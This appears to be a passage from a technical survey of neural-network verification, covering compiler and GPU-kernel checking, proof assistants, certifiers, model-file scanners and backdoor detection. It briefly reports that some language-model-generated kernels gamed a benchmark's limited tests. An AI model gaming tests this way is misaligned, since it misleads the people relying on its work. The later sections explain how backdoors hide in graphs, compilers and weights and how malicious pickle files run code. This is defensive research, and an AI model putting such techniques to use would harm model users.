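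A later tool makes exact checks on a narrower part of MLIR. In *First-Class Verification Dialects for MLIR*, Fehr, Fan and colleagues (2025) defined the precise meaning of MLIR's integer operations and tested three compiler passes. They generated all 443,106 functions with one or two operations and a small set of constants, added 100,000 random functions with up to 100 operations, and checked the compiler's output for each. The 1.6 million checks took 8.5 hours on a 32-core machine, and in every group fewer than 1.3% timed out.

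They found five bugs, all of which the developers have fixed. The bugs concern poison, MLIR's marker for a result that a program must not rely on. An operation called select returns x if a condition is true and y otherwise, and it ignores poison in the value it doesn't return. For true-or-false values, MLIR replaced it with a combination of "and" and "or". The two versions agree on all ordinary values, so an ordinary test is unlikely to reveal the difference. But "and" and "or" return poison if either input is poison, so the compiler could turn a well-defined result into an undefined one, which later passes may handle in any way.

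Fehr and colleagues also rewrote 66 of the compiler's simplifications in a form that their tool can prove once, and proved them for integers of up to 64 bits. The proofs establish bit-for-bit equality, so the simplifications preserve any property of the original program. The tool does not cover floating-point operations or loops. It can check integer arithmetic on single values, such as that in a quantised network, but not a whole matrix product.

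### Comparing a GPU kernel with a reference

Compilers also call kernels that experts wrote by hand, and a proof about the compiler's rules doesn't cover the code in those kernels. A GPU kernel is hard to check because thousands of threads run at once. If one thread reads a memory location while another writes to it, the result depends on which happens first. Such a data race may cause an error only very rarely, or only on other hardware. Driscoll and colleagues mention a widely cited GPU tutorial that relies on threads staying in step automatically, which NVIDIA's platform stopped guaranteeing after CUDA 9.0.

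Their tool, Volta, compares an optimised kernel with a simple reference kernel. It reads PTX, the intermediate language for NVIDIA GPUs, and works in four steps:

1. It runs each thread with symbols instead of numbers until the thread reaches a barrier, a point where threads wait for one another.
2. It records which shared memory locations each thread reads and writes, and reports a race if two threads conflict before the barrier. It also reports a deadlock if every thread is stuck.
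3. At the end, it has a formula for every output in terms of the inputs.
4. It does the same for the other kernel and determines whether the formulas are equal over the reals.

The tool tries only one order of running the threads. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if this order has no race or deadlock, every other order gives the same formulas. They checked the main part of this proof with Agda, a program that verifies formal proofs.

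Softmax shows what step 4 involves. For two inputs, a simple kernel and an optimised one compute the first output as follows:

```
simple:     y0 = e^x0 / (e^x0 + e^x1)

optimised:  M  = max(x0, x1)
            y0 = e^(x0 − M) / (e^(x0 − M) + e^(x1 − M))
```

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first, so they are equal over the reals. FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention in language models, uses a version of the second formula that updates M as it reads the inputs. Volta proves that this version is also equal to the first formula.

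In binary32, the two kernels can give different answers. For x0 = 100 and x1 = 99, the optimised kernel correctly returns about 0.73. The simple kernel computes e^100, about 2.7 × 10^43, which is too large for the format and overflows to infinity. It then divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN. The optimisation improved the program here, but a proof that the formulas are equal over the reals would also accept the reverse change, from the safe formula to the one that overflows.

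Driscoll and colleagues chose this kind of equality because optimised kernels almost never match their references bit for bit. To extend a proof about the network to the kernel, a developer would still need a bound on the kernel's rounding error, and Murray's bound doesn't yet cover optimised kernels.

Volta took under three minutes to check the formulas for each of its test kernels, which include convolutions, matrix products and attention. It requires fixed tensor sizes and a fixed number of threads, so a proof for vectors of length 1,024 doesn't cover length 2,048. It also excludes some newer ways of synchronising threads. Because it analyses PTX, users have to trust NVIDIA's translation from PTX to machine code.

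### Kernels written by language models

Language models can now write GPU kernels faster than experts can review them. The KernelBench benchmark tests whether a model can write a faster kernel for a given PyTorch program. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reports that a follow-up to the benchmark found some generated kernels that exploit its limited tests, appearing correct and fast on the benchmark's inputs but failing on others. Comparing outputs is therefore less reliable for these kernels than for a compiler, because a system optimised to pass the tests may exploit any gaps in them.

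*LARK* (Constantinides and Cheng, 2026) uses language models to write the proofs as well. The tool translates a kernel into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An agent splits the kernel into segments, and Lean checks that they together make up the whole kernel, so the tool doesn't have to prove a large kernel equivalent in one step. Lean rejects any invalid proof the language model writes. People only have to review the definitions of what each operation does, once for each programming language.

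With the model GLM 5.3, LARK fully verified 10 of 12 simpler kernels from the KernelCraft benchmark. With Opus 5.5, it verified all five more complex ones. Constantinides and Cheng also picked ten production kernels at random from popular open-source software for running language models. LARK verified nine and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth. Ten kernels are too few to estimate how common such bugs are, but the result shows that the method works on code people use.

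LARK assumes exact arithmetic, so it can miss the same floating-point errors as Volta. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* reports Lean proofs of equality over floating-point values for a broad set of basic kernels, and uses a separate tool, VerCors, to check memory safety and data races. The paper also reports errors in generated kernels that had passed both ordinary tests and verification over the reals or the integers. The paper's proofs depend on explicit assumptions, so anyone carrying a network-level proof over to such a kernel has to check that these assumptions hold for the network's values.

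### Models spread over several devices

Large language models often don't fit on one GPU, so engineers split them across several. To multiply a vector by a large matrix, for example, one GPU can multiply the first half of the vector by the matching rows of the matrix, while another multiplies the second half by the remaining rows. Adding the two results gives the full product. If the program leaves out that addition or splits the matrix along the wrong axis, the output is wrong even if every kernel is correct.

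*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) describes a check for such mistakes. The tool puts the graph for a single device and the graph for several devices into an e-graph, a structure that groups expressions known to be equal. It then repeatedly applies rewrite rules. One rule might state that a matrix product equals the sum of the products of its two halves. When a rule shows that two expressions are equal, the tool merges their groups. If the outputs of both graphs end up in the same group, the models are equivalent.

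A rule for splitting a product has to treat the regrouped sum as equal to the original, so this check also ignores rounding. The result is only as reliable as the rules, which developers can extend. If the outputs don't end up in the same group, there may be a bug, or the tool may lack a rule it needs.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares this approach with two others. TrainVerify proves that a plan for training a language model on many devices is mathematically equivalent to a specification of the model. TTrace runs both versions and compares their internal tensors and final outputs. It estimates how much of each difference rounding could explain, which helps locate a bug, but it provides evidence only for the inputs it ran.

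The same paper deals with the related problem of comparing implementations of one model that different teams wrote in different frameworks. The two programs may divide the work into different operators from the start, and the rules needed to match them are often specific to a framework and hard to list in advance.

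## What does writing the network in a proof assistant add?

Writing the network in a proof assistant puts the network, the arithmetic and the specification into one formal language, so a small program can check every step of a proof about them. It also makes authors write down assumptions that other tools leave implicit, such as whether the numbers are real numbers or binary32 floats. This approach does not yet cover the GPU kernels that run most large networks, and bit-exact models of floating-point arithmetic run very slowly.

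A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle/HOL are well-known examples. In Lean, a claim about the |x1 − x2| network could look like this:

```lean
theorem net_is_distance (x1 x2 : ℝ) :
    max (x1 - x2) 0 + max (x2 - x1) 0 = |x1 - x2|
```

The author would then prove this, for instance by treating x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≤ x2 as separate cases. The ℝ in the first line makes x1 and x2 real numbers, so the claim is clearly not about binary32, where it doesn't always hold.

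People seldom write out every step of a proof. Search routines fill in many of the steps, and language models increasingly help. This software is large and can contain bugs, but every finished proof has to pass the proof kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of the logic. A bug in a search routine can therefore lead to a rejected proof but not to a false theorem. Users still have to trust the proof kernel and any axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. They also have to read the definitions, because if someone copies a weight as 2 instead of 1, the proof kernel will accept valid proofs about the wrong network.

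Researchers have worked on neural networks in proof assistants for some time. Certigrad, a 2017 machine-learning system written in an earlier version of Lean, came with a proof that the gradients it samples during training are correct on average. In 2023, Brucker and Stell built tools in Isabelle/HOL for importing networks and proving safety or correctness properties. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a much broader system, the Lean 4 library TorchLean.

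### One graph, several kinds of numbers

A network verifier usually analyses an exported copy of the network, and the export can change what the network computes. TorchLean is meant to make that copy unnecessary. A developer writes the network in Lean, in a style close to PyTorch, and TorchLean translates it into a graph. For the small network, the graph would look roughly like this:

```
node 1: input                                     2 numbers
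node 2: linear (1, −1), (−1, 1)    from node 1    2 numbers
node 3: relu                       from node 2    2 numbers
node 4: linear (1, 1)              from node 3    1 number
```

Each node uses only earlier ones, so a program can evaluate the graph from top to bottom, and a proof can go through it in the same order. The graph doesn't specify what kind of numbers the nodes use, and the table shows three choices.

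| Numbers | Inputs | y | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | x1 = 2^24, x2 = −1 | 16,777,217 | Theorems about the mathematical function |
| Binary32 | x1 = 2^24, x2 = −1 | 16,777,216 | The result of a program that follows the IEEE rules |
| Intervals | Both from −100 to 100 | 0 to 400 | Bounds for a whole region of inputs |

A bound for node 3 therefore applies to the values the program computes at that node, without any conversion.

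Lean has fast built-in floating-point numbers, but code outside its logic implements them, so the proof kernel can't check proofs about them. George and colleagues therefore redefined binary32 inside Lean, bit by bit, including NaN and the two zeros. They proved that each core operation in this definition returns the exact result rounded once, as long as all results are finite.

The definition of the arithmetic is precise but slow to run. In an experiment with a neural controller, a search for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with this arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

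In TorchLean, a tensor's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects a program whose shapes don't fit together. Types can also catch mistakes that don't change the output's shape. For example, a program that adds a bias to the scores for a batch of images should add one constant per label. With ten images and ten labels, a program that adds one constant per image instead still returns a 10 × 10 table. Mainstream frameworks automatically repeat the smaller tensor to make the sizes fit, whereas in TorchLean this repetition is an explicit step with its own type. If the program uses separate variables for the number of images and the number of labels, the type checker rejects the wrong version, even if both numbers are ten in every test.

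### What TorchLean proves

One theorem establishes that, for a restricted class of programs, the graph translated from a program returns the same result as the program for all inputs and weights, or fails with the same error. A proof for arbitrary TorchLean programs is still future work.

Another theorem covers backpropagation, the procedure training uses to calculate how a small change in each weight or input would change the output. It works backwards through the graph, so in the small network at (5, 3), it starts with 1 at y and passes 1 to both hidden units. The first unit is active and passes the 1 on, while the second is inactive and passes on 0. The result is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, so a small increase in x1 increases the distance by the same amount.

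George and colleagues prove that if the rule for each operator is correct, this procedure gives the correct derivatives over the real numbers for any graph. They have proved the rules for convolutions, softmax and many other operators, but not for pooling or for complete GPT-style models. The theorem excludes points where the derivative doesn't exist, such as (3, 3), where the distance has a kink.

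Correct derivatives matter for training and for some safety properties, such as whether a controller keeps moving a machine towards its target. They add nothing to a proof about a classifier's outputs, because a deployed classifier never runs backpropagation.

A third result, that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention, is much weaker than it may seem. The paper's simplified listing defines FlashAttention as ordinary attention and ignores the settings that control how the computation is divided up. The proof is one word, `rfl`, which means that both sides are equal by definition. George and colleagues state that their theorem does not verify any CUDA implementation. Volta, by contrast, compares the code of two kernels.

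To run larger models, TorchLean can call CUDA kernels and NVIDIA's libraries through Lean's foreign function interface. The wrapper can check shapes and number formats before the call, but Lean's proof kernel never checks the CUDA code. Each theorem is about an operator's definition in Lean, so it applies to the GPU's result only if that result matches the definition. Developers can test whether they match, but George and colleagues have not proved that they do for any GPU kernel. They also assume that the processor's binary32 arithmetic matches their definition of it.

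### Bounds from inside and outside Lean

TorchLean can compute bounds itself, either as intervals or with CROWN, which bounds each value by linear expressions. It can also import bounds from an outside tool and check them against the graph. George and colleagues tried both on 30 properties of MNIST networks in VNN-COMP format.

| Method | Where it ran | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
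| Intervals | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with adjusted bounds | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | Outside tool, CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN | Outside tool, GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The outside tool proved more than twice as many properties. Its GPU results count as TorchLean results only after the checker in Lean has replayed them.

The paper describes the Lean results as verified, but the proofs do not cover two parts of the experiment. A Python script converted the ONNX networks and specifications into files for Lean, the kind of export step that TorchLean is meant to make unnecessary. The program that recomputed the bounds used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers instead of the bit-by-bit definition. A positive result therefore means that a program written in Lean accepted the bounds, which is weaker than a theorem whose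 every step the proof kernel has checked.

A separate test used a single-layer classifier that maps 64 pixels to ten digits. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 per pixel. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds. The experiments show that the method works from end to end, but on far smaller networks than specialised verifiers can handle.

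### Checking an answer instead of the tool

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to Marabou, an established network verifier. Marabou is a large program that runs on several platforms, and proving all of it correct would be close to infeasible. They therefore have Marabou produce a certificate with each proof, and a much simpler program checks the certificate. Imandra is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so they could write the checker and prove it correct in the same language.

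Suppose that y in the small network must stay below 201 when both inputs lie between −100 and 100. Marabou looks for a violation, an input for which y is at least 201. Each ReLU is either active, returning its input, or inactive, returning 0. Once the verifier has fixed which of these applies to each unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain. If the first unit is active and the second is inactive, they include these six:

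```
y − 201         ≥ 0     the output violates the limit
100 − x1        ≥ 0     x1 is at most 100
x2 + 100        ≥ 0     x2 is at least −100
x1 − x2 − h1    = 0     the first unit is active
−h2             ≥ 0     the second unit returns 0
h1 + h2 − y     = 0     y is the sum of both units
```

Adding up the left sides cancels every variable and leaves −1. But each line requires its left side to be zero or positive, so no input can satisfy all six lines, and this case contains no violation.

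This is a Farkas certificate. Such a certificate assigns a multiplier to each line, and the multiplier for an inequality must not be negative. In the example, all the multipliers are 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear equations and inequalities has no solution.

The verifier needs a certificate for every combination of active and inactive units:

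| First unit | Second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | −1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 |
| Active | Active | −201 |
| Inactive | Inactive | −201 |

The full certificate is a tree. Each branching point records the ReLU that Marabou split into two cases, and each endpoint holds the multipliers for one contradiction. Marabou has to search for the splits and multipliers, using elaborate methods to choose the next ReLU to split and to solve the linear systems. The checker only has to confirm that each split belongs to a ReLU in the network and check each contradiction by multiplication and addition.

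The checker's correctness proof follows the structure of the tree. At an endpoint, a negative sum rules out a solution. At a branching point, any solution must belong to one of the two cases, so if neither case has a solution, there is none. Desmartin and colleagues needed only the easier half of Farkas' lemma, that a contradiction rules out a solution. The other half affects whether Marabou can always produce a certificate, but not whether an accepted one is valid.

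The checker calculates with exact numbers, so rounding can't make a positive sum look negative. If Marabou wrongly reported that no violation existed, as MIPVerify did under attack, no certificate could pass the check. When Marabou does report a violation, it already supplies a counterexample, which serves as the certificate.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on a collision-prediction network with 137 ReLU units and a robot controller with 32. They left out certificates of 5 MB or more, and the checker accepted all the others, 276 for the first network and 180 for the second. The table gives the average times.

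| | Collision prediction | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Earlier C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Verified checker in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Checking was simpler than searching, but the verified checker took more than four times as long as Marabou and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. The C++ checker uses floating-point arithmetic and has no correctness proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to exact arithmetic and to data structures that make proofs easier but programs slower.

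They also switched off some of Marabou's shortcuts for narrowing the range of a ReLU's values. These shortcuts are necessary for larger networks, but the correctness proof doesn't cover them yet. The proof also starts from Marabou's list of equations and bounds, so if Marabou misread the network file, the certificate could be valid for a different network.

### A certifier with a proof of its own code

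When the tool is small enough, its developers can verify the tool itself. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this for Lipschitz-based certification in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. Murray later found false certificates for this certifier in binary32.

They had a practical reason to verify it, since an earlier, unverified certifier that uses the same approach contained several errors. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubled those in the next, which barely changes the function the network computes. The unverified certifier then calculated a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly labelled and robust to perturbations of size 1.58, but the researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. Another bug made it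 certify any output in which all the scores were equal, even though the slightest change could alter the label.

Tobler and colleagues wrote the new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each function requires and guarantees, and Dafny tries to prove that the code meets the guarantee. Dafny relies on an automatic solver and has no small proof kernel, so users have to trust more software than they do with Lean. They also have to trust a few standard facts about matrices that Tobler and colleagues assumed as axioms.

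The certifier computes its Lipschitz constant by multiplying the operator norms of the layers. A layer's operator norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so it adds no factor. In the small network, the first layer turns (1, −1) into (2, −2), and its norm is 2. The second layer's norm is √2. The product is about 2.83, twice the network's true Lipschitz constant of √2. For the alarm that sounds above a distance of 1, the certifier would guarantee the result for (5, 3) only within about 0.35 of that input, instead of 0.7.

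Overestimating the constant is safe, but underestimating it can lead to false certificates. The unverified certifier used power iteration, which repeatedly applies the weights to a starting vector and approaches the norm from below. A bad starting vector can make the estimate much too low. For example, the first layer of the small network turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), so starting from (1, 1) gives an estimated norm of 0.

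Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Each step multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, the matrix with rows and columns swapped, which squares the norm. The method then takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never below the norm, and takes one further square root for each step to undo the squaring. For a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, the norm is 2, and the method gives:

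| Steps | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 2.001 |

The certifier also uses upper bounds for square roots. It calculates them with an ancient method that approaches √2, for example, through 2, 1.5, 1.41667 and 1.414216, all of which are too large. It works with exact fractions, and when it cuts numbers to 16 decimal places to save time, it adds a bound on the resulting error.

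The networks in the tests had 1,024 hidden units for MNIST, 1,664 for Fashion MNIST and 1,536 for CIFAR-10. Calculating the Lipschitz constants took 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST and hours for CIFAR-10, but certifying each output then took about 8 milliseconds. For Fashion MNIST, 79.54% of the test images were both correctly labelled and certified, 0.03 percentage points below the unverified certifier's figure. For CIFAR-10, the figure was 35.95%, which was 0.22 points below. The proof therefore added computing time but barely reduced these percentages. Murray has since shown how to run Gram iteration in binary64 with a proved bound on its rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster.

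Exact fractions prevent rounding errors in the certifier but not in the network. The certifier receives an output v′ and guarantees that v′ is robust for every input v that the network maps to v′ in real arithmetic. A program running in binary32 usually returns a slightly different output, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the program. The formal specification also excludes networks with biases.

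### What each system takes on trust

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold but that nobody has proved correct. The table compares the trusted bases of the three systems and Murray's floating-point certifier. The rows on kernels and hardware concern the deployed network.

| | TorchLean | Marabou checker in Imandra | Tobler and colleagues | Murray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
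| Proof system | Lean's proof kernel | Imandra | Dafny, its solver and axioms about matrices | Rocq's proof kernel and axioms about matrix norms |
| Importer | Python script for ONNX files; none for networks written in TorchLean | Marabou's translation of the network into equations | Code that reads weights and outputs from text | Unverified Python code |
| Arithmetic model | Reals, binary32 or intervals, depending on the theorem | Reals | Reals | Binary32, with each operation rounded individually |
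| Compiler | Lean's compiler, for checks that run as programs | Imandra's execution of the checker | Dafny's compiler | Python, running a certifier without a proof of its code |
| Kernels | Assumed to match the definitions in Lean; tests only | Not covered | Not covered | Must follow the rounding model; fused kernels not covered |
| Hardware | Assumed to match the binary32 definition | Not covered | Not covered | Assumed to follow the IEEE rules |

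## Can inspecting code, binaries or model files reveal hidden behaviour?

Inspection can reveal some hidden behaviour, depending on where an attacker has put it. The behaviour can be in code that runs when a program loads the model file, in the network's graph, in the compiler's output or in the weights. Code in a model file is the easiest to find. Researchers have proved that no efficient inspection can find certain backdoors in the weights, even with full access to the network.

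### Model files that run code

Many developers save networks with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the object. For the first layer of the |x1 − x2| network, the instructions would amount to this:

```
import the function that builds a tensor
put the numbers 1, −1, −1, 1 and the sizes 2, 2 on a stack
call the function with them
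```

The pickle format doesn't restrict which functions a file can import and call. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that this lets pickle store almost any Python object. It also lets an attacker include a call that runs operating-system commands as soon as somebody loads the model. Researchers have found files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of the computer.

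Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to prevent this. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a file contains only a short header and raw numbers. The weights of the small network would look roughly like this:

```
header   layer1.weight   binary32, 2 × 2, bytes 0–15
         layer2.weight   binary32, 1 × 2, bytes 16–23
data     1  −1  −1  1  1  1
```

A program that loads this file only has to read the header and copy the numbers into arrays, but mistakes are still possible. An audit by the security company Trail of Bits (2023) listed problems with malformed and ambiguous headers, and found that the separate tool for converting PyTorch files could run arbitrary code. The format also leaves out the graph, which often comes from Python code that someone must also inspect.

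Other formats store the whole network, including its graph, as data. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined tools that advertise this approach as a secure way to share complete models. It reported six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a file run arbitrary code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, which stores the architecture as structured text. A data format therefore protects users only if the program that reads it has no such flaws and the operators a file can name are harmless. TensorFlow's SavedModel format, for example, includes operators that can access files and the network.

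Pickle remains common. In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second covers only new repositories, but they suggest that newer projects use pickle less. A device that runs generated C code never loads a pickle file, though the computer that generates the code may.

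### How often file scanners are wrong

A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and lists the functions the file would import. ModelScan checks these functions against a list of dangerous ones, and Fickling checks them against a list of permitted ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, checks them against both kinds of list.

The name of a function often isn't enough to tell whether a file is malicious. For example, many harmless object-detection models rebuild a layer with Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, but an attack can use `getattr` too. If a scanner ignores `getattr` to avoid false alarms, it may miss an attack.

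The table shows how several tools performed in two studies from 2026. Qin and colleagues used 959 benign and 92 malicious files. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) used the 252 benign and 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues collected.

| Tool | Benign files flagged (Qin and colleagues) | Malicious files missed (Qin and colleagues) | Benign files flagged (Ali and Case) | Malicious files missed (Ali and Case) |
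|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 100% | 97.6% |
| ModelAudit | – | – | 36.1% | 2.4% |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 0% | – | – |
| ModelShield | – | – | 0% | 44.0% |

Two studies report conflicting results for the scanner Fickling, although most of the malicious files they tested were the same. It missed almost none of them in one study and almost all of them in the other. Ali and Case report that it couldn't parse PyTorch's archive files, while Qin and colleagues report that it completed 98.9% of its scans. The teams may have used different versions or settings, or counted warnings differently. Before relying on a scanner, it is therefore worth testing the installed version on files known to be malicious.

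Qin and colleagues developed DITTO to account for how a file uses each function. It follows the loading process step by step, recording risky calls instead of making them. A language model then checks whether the recorded calls look like normal reconstruction. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mainly demonstrations that do no real damage, but with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes.

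ModelShield, the tool by Ali and Case, loads and runs the model in a separate process and records that process's requests to the operating system. It raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files. Of these, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message, so whether they count as misses depends on the definition of "malicious". Another nine needed Windows or software that wasn't installed, and these misses are more worrying because the files could do harm on a user's computer.

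Qin and colleagues calculated their error rates only from files that a scanner finished analysing, and ModelScan failed to finish on about a fifth of the files. In *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), ModelScan classified 67 groups of files without error but returned no verdict on the other 68, 48 of which were malicious. A company that treats "no warning" as "safe" would have accepted all 48. The test files were synthetic, so the proportions may differ for real models.

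Because malicious files are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 recent models on Hugging Face with ModelShield and found 41 malicious ones. At DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7%, a scanner would flag about 700 harmless models, and at PickleScan's 28.7%, about 30,000. ModelScan detected only 29% of the 41 malicious models, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These percentages exclude any malicious models that ModelShield missed.

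Attackers who know a scanner's rules can write files that avoid them, so a clean result is weak evidence against a determined attacker.

Restricted loaders block any function that isn't on a list of permitted ones. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, PyTorch's default loader blocked all 84 malicious files, but also 95 of the 252 benign ones. PickleBall, which derives a separate list from the source code of each machine-learning library, also blocked all 84 malicious files, but only 51 of the benign ones. Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might still find a harmful combination of permitted functions, though they know of no such attack.

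### Extra operators in the graph

A file that is safe to load can still contain a network with a backdoor. Retraining from scratch on clean data removes a backdoor in the weights but not one in the graph, because training changes the weights and keeps the operators. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar et al., 2022) first drew attention to backdoors in the graph. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), these backdoors use new or rewired operators to detect the trigger, and survive both weight resets and fine-tuning.

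In the small network, an architectural backdoor could be a fifth node that takes the inputs directly and adds 100 to y for one particular pair of numbers. An inspector who compared the graph with the intended architecture would notice the extra node. But a real graph can have thousands of nodes, many of them harmless shortcuts between distant layers. If the attacker also published the architecture, the inspector has no clean version to compare it with.

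In generated C, the extra node becomes extra code. A structural coverage tool may flag this code if it contains a branch that no test has taken, but not if it uses only arithmetic.

The survey also describes architectural backdoors that leak or manipulate the outputs of other users whose requests are in the same batch. Data-flow analysis suits this problem well because it can determine whether any path in the graph leads from one request to another request's output. If no such path exists, the graph can't leak data in this way, whatever its weights are.

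### Backdoors that appear during compilation

*ImpNet* (2022) showed that an altered compiler can add a backdoor to a network whose training data, weights and graph are all clean. In tests on image and language models, the trigger worked every time and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. In the paper's comparison of image backdoors, an architectural backdoor worked about 89% of the time and reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

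Nothing in the model file reveals a backdoor of this kind, so an inspector has to examine the binary. The ImpNet paper reports doing this for the language model BERT with Ghidra, a tool that translates machine code back into more readable code. The program's top-level control flow hadn't changed, but a function of about 12,000 lines had grown by about 600. The paper describes detection from the compiled model as intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knows the exact attack.

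An inspector who also has a clean compiler can compile the same model again and compare the two binaries. This should expose the extra code, provided that the compiler gives the same output each time. Translation validation should also reject the altered program, because its output for the trigger is wrong. Comparing outputs on random inputs would probably not help, since they are unlikely to include the trigger.

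Even an unaltered compiler can activate a backdoor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that produces a model that behaves normally until an official compiler processes it. In its tests, the trigger succeeded no more often than chance before compilation and every time afterwards, while the two versions agreed on all clean inputs. The effect is similar to that of networks built to depend on the number format or the summation order.

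In this case, inspecting the compiler would reveal nothing malicious, and testing the model before compilation would miss the backdoor. The usual comparison between the model and the compiled program on ordinary inputs would also miss it, as would a proof that the two are equal over the real numbers if the difference comes from rounding. A useful check would have to cover the compiled program's arithmetic and the inputs that contain the trigger.

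### Recovering a network from its binary

An auditor who receives only a binary can try to turn it back into a network. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, built a tool called BTD that does this for programs from several deep learning compilers, in three steps:

1. A trained classifier identifies the operator that each function in the binary carries out.
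2. BTD runs the program and observes how data pass between the functions, which gives the graph.
3. It runs parts of the program with symbols instead of numbers to work out the tensor sizes and find the weights.

BTD reportedly recovers the full specification of networks with millions of weights, even from fully optimised binaries, and the recovered weights are identical or nearly identical to the originals.

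Some of this information is surprisingly easy to find. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes code generated by the TVM compiler in which a function begins by checking the sizes of its arguments, so the sizes appear as constants in the code. In one example they are 1, 28, 28, 28 and 4, the compiler's rearranged layout for a single input with 112 channels of 28 × 28 numbers. NeuroDeX also recovers number types, which helps with quantised networks.

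The auditor can check whether the network recovered from the binary has the same operators, connections and weights as the approved model file. This could reveal a missing bias, outdated weights or an extra layer. The comparison has to allow for legitimate changes, such as folding batch normalisation into the weights. It also needs a tolerance where the recovered weights are only nearly identical, and a small deliberate change could fall within it.

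Recovering the network from a binary might not expose a backdoor like ImpNet's. A classifier that assigns each function to a known operator could still label a function as a convolution after someone has added code to it, and the recovered network would then show no sign of the added code. The auditor should also run the recovered network and the binary on the same inputs, although this only helps if one of the inputs contains the trigger.

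An accurate decompiler also makes it easier to copy a company's network or attack it. Liu and colleagues show that BTD helps with both.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor can still be in the weights even if the graph and the binary are both faithful to the approved model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) has the strongest results on this. It considers a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, and proves two main results that differ in what the customer can inspect.

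The first works on any model and assumes that the customer can only run the model and observe its outputs. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored model checks its input for a valid signature and returns the attacker's chosen answer if it finds one. To discover the backdoor by testing, the customer would have to forge a signature, which no efficient method can do if the scheme is secure.

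The second result holds even if the customer can inspect the architecture, the weights and the training data. It covers certain training methods that choose part of the network at random and then learn only how to combine that part's outputs. The attacker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one trained without tampering.

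Reading the program can't solve this problem, because the code is the same for both networks and correctly computes the function that each network's weights define. C code generated from a network would show every weight as a constant, but the theorem rules out any efficient test that would let a reviewer recognise the tampered ones.

A robustness proof can still rule out a backdoor near a particular input. If a verifier proves that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel alters an image's label, then no trigger of that size exists for that image. But a fast verifier can't reliably find such proofs for networks without backdoors trained by these methods. If it could, its failures on backdoored networks would reveal which networks had backdoors, contradicting the theorem.

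The second result applies to specific training methods, and Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It doesn't show that someone can hide a backdoor this well in every kind of network.

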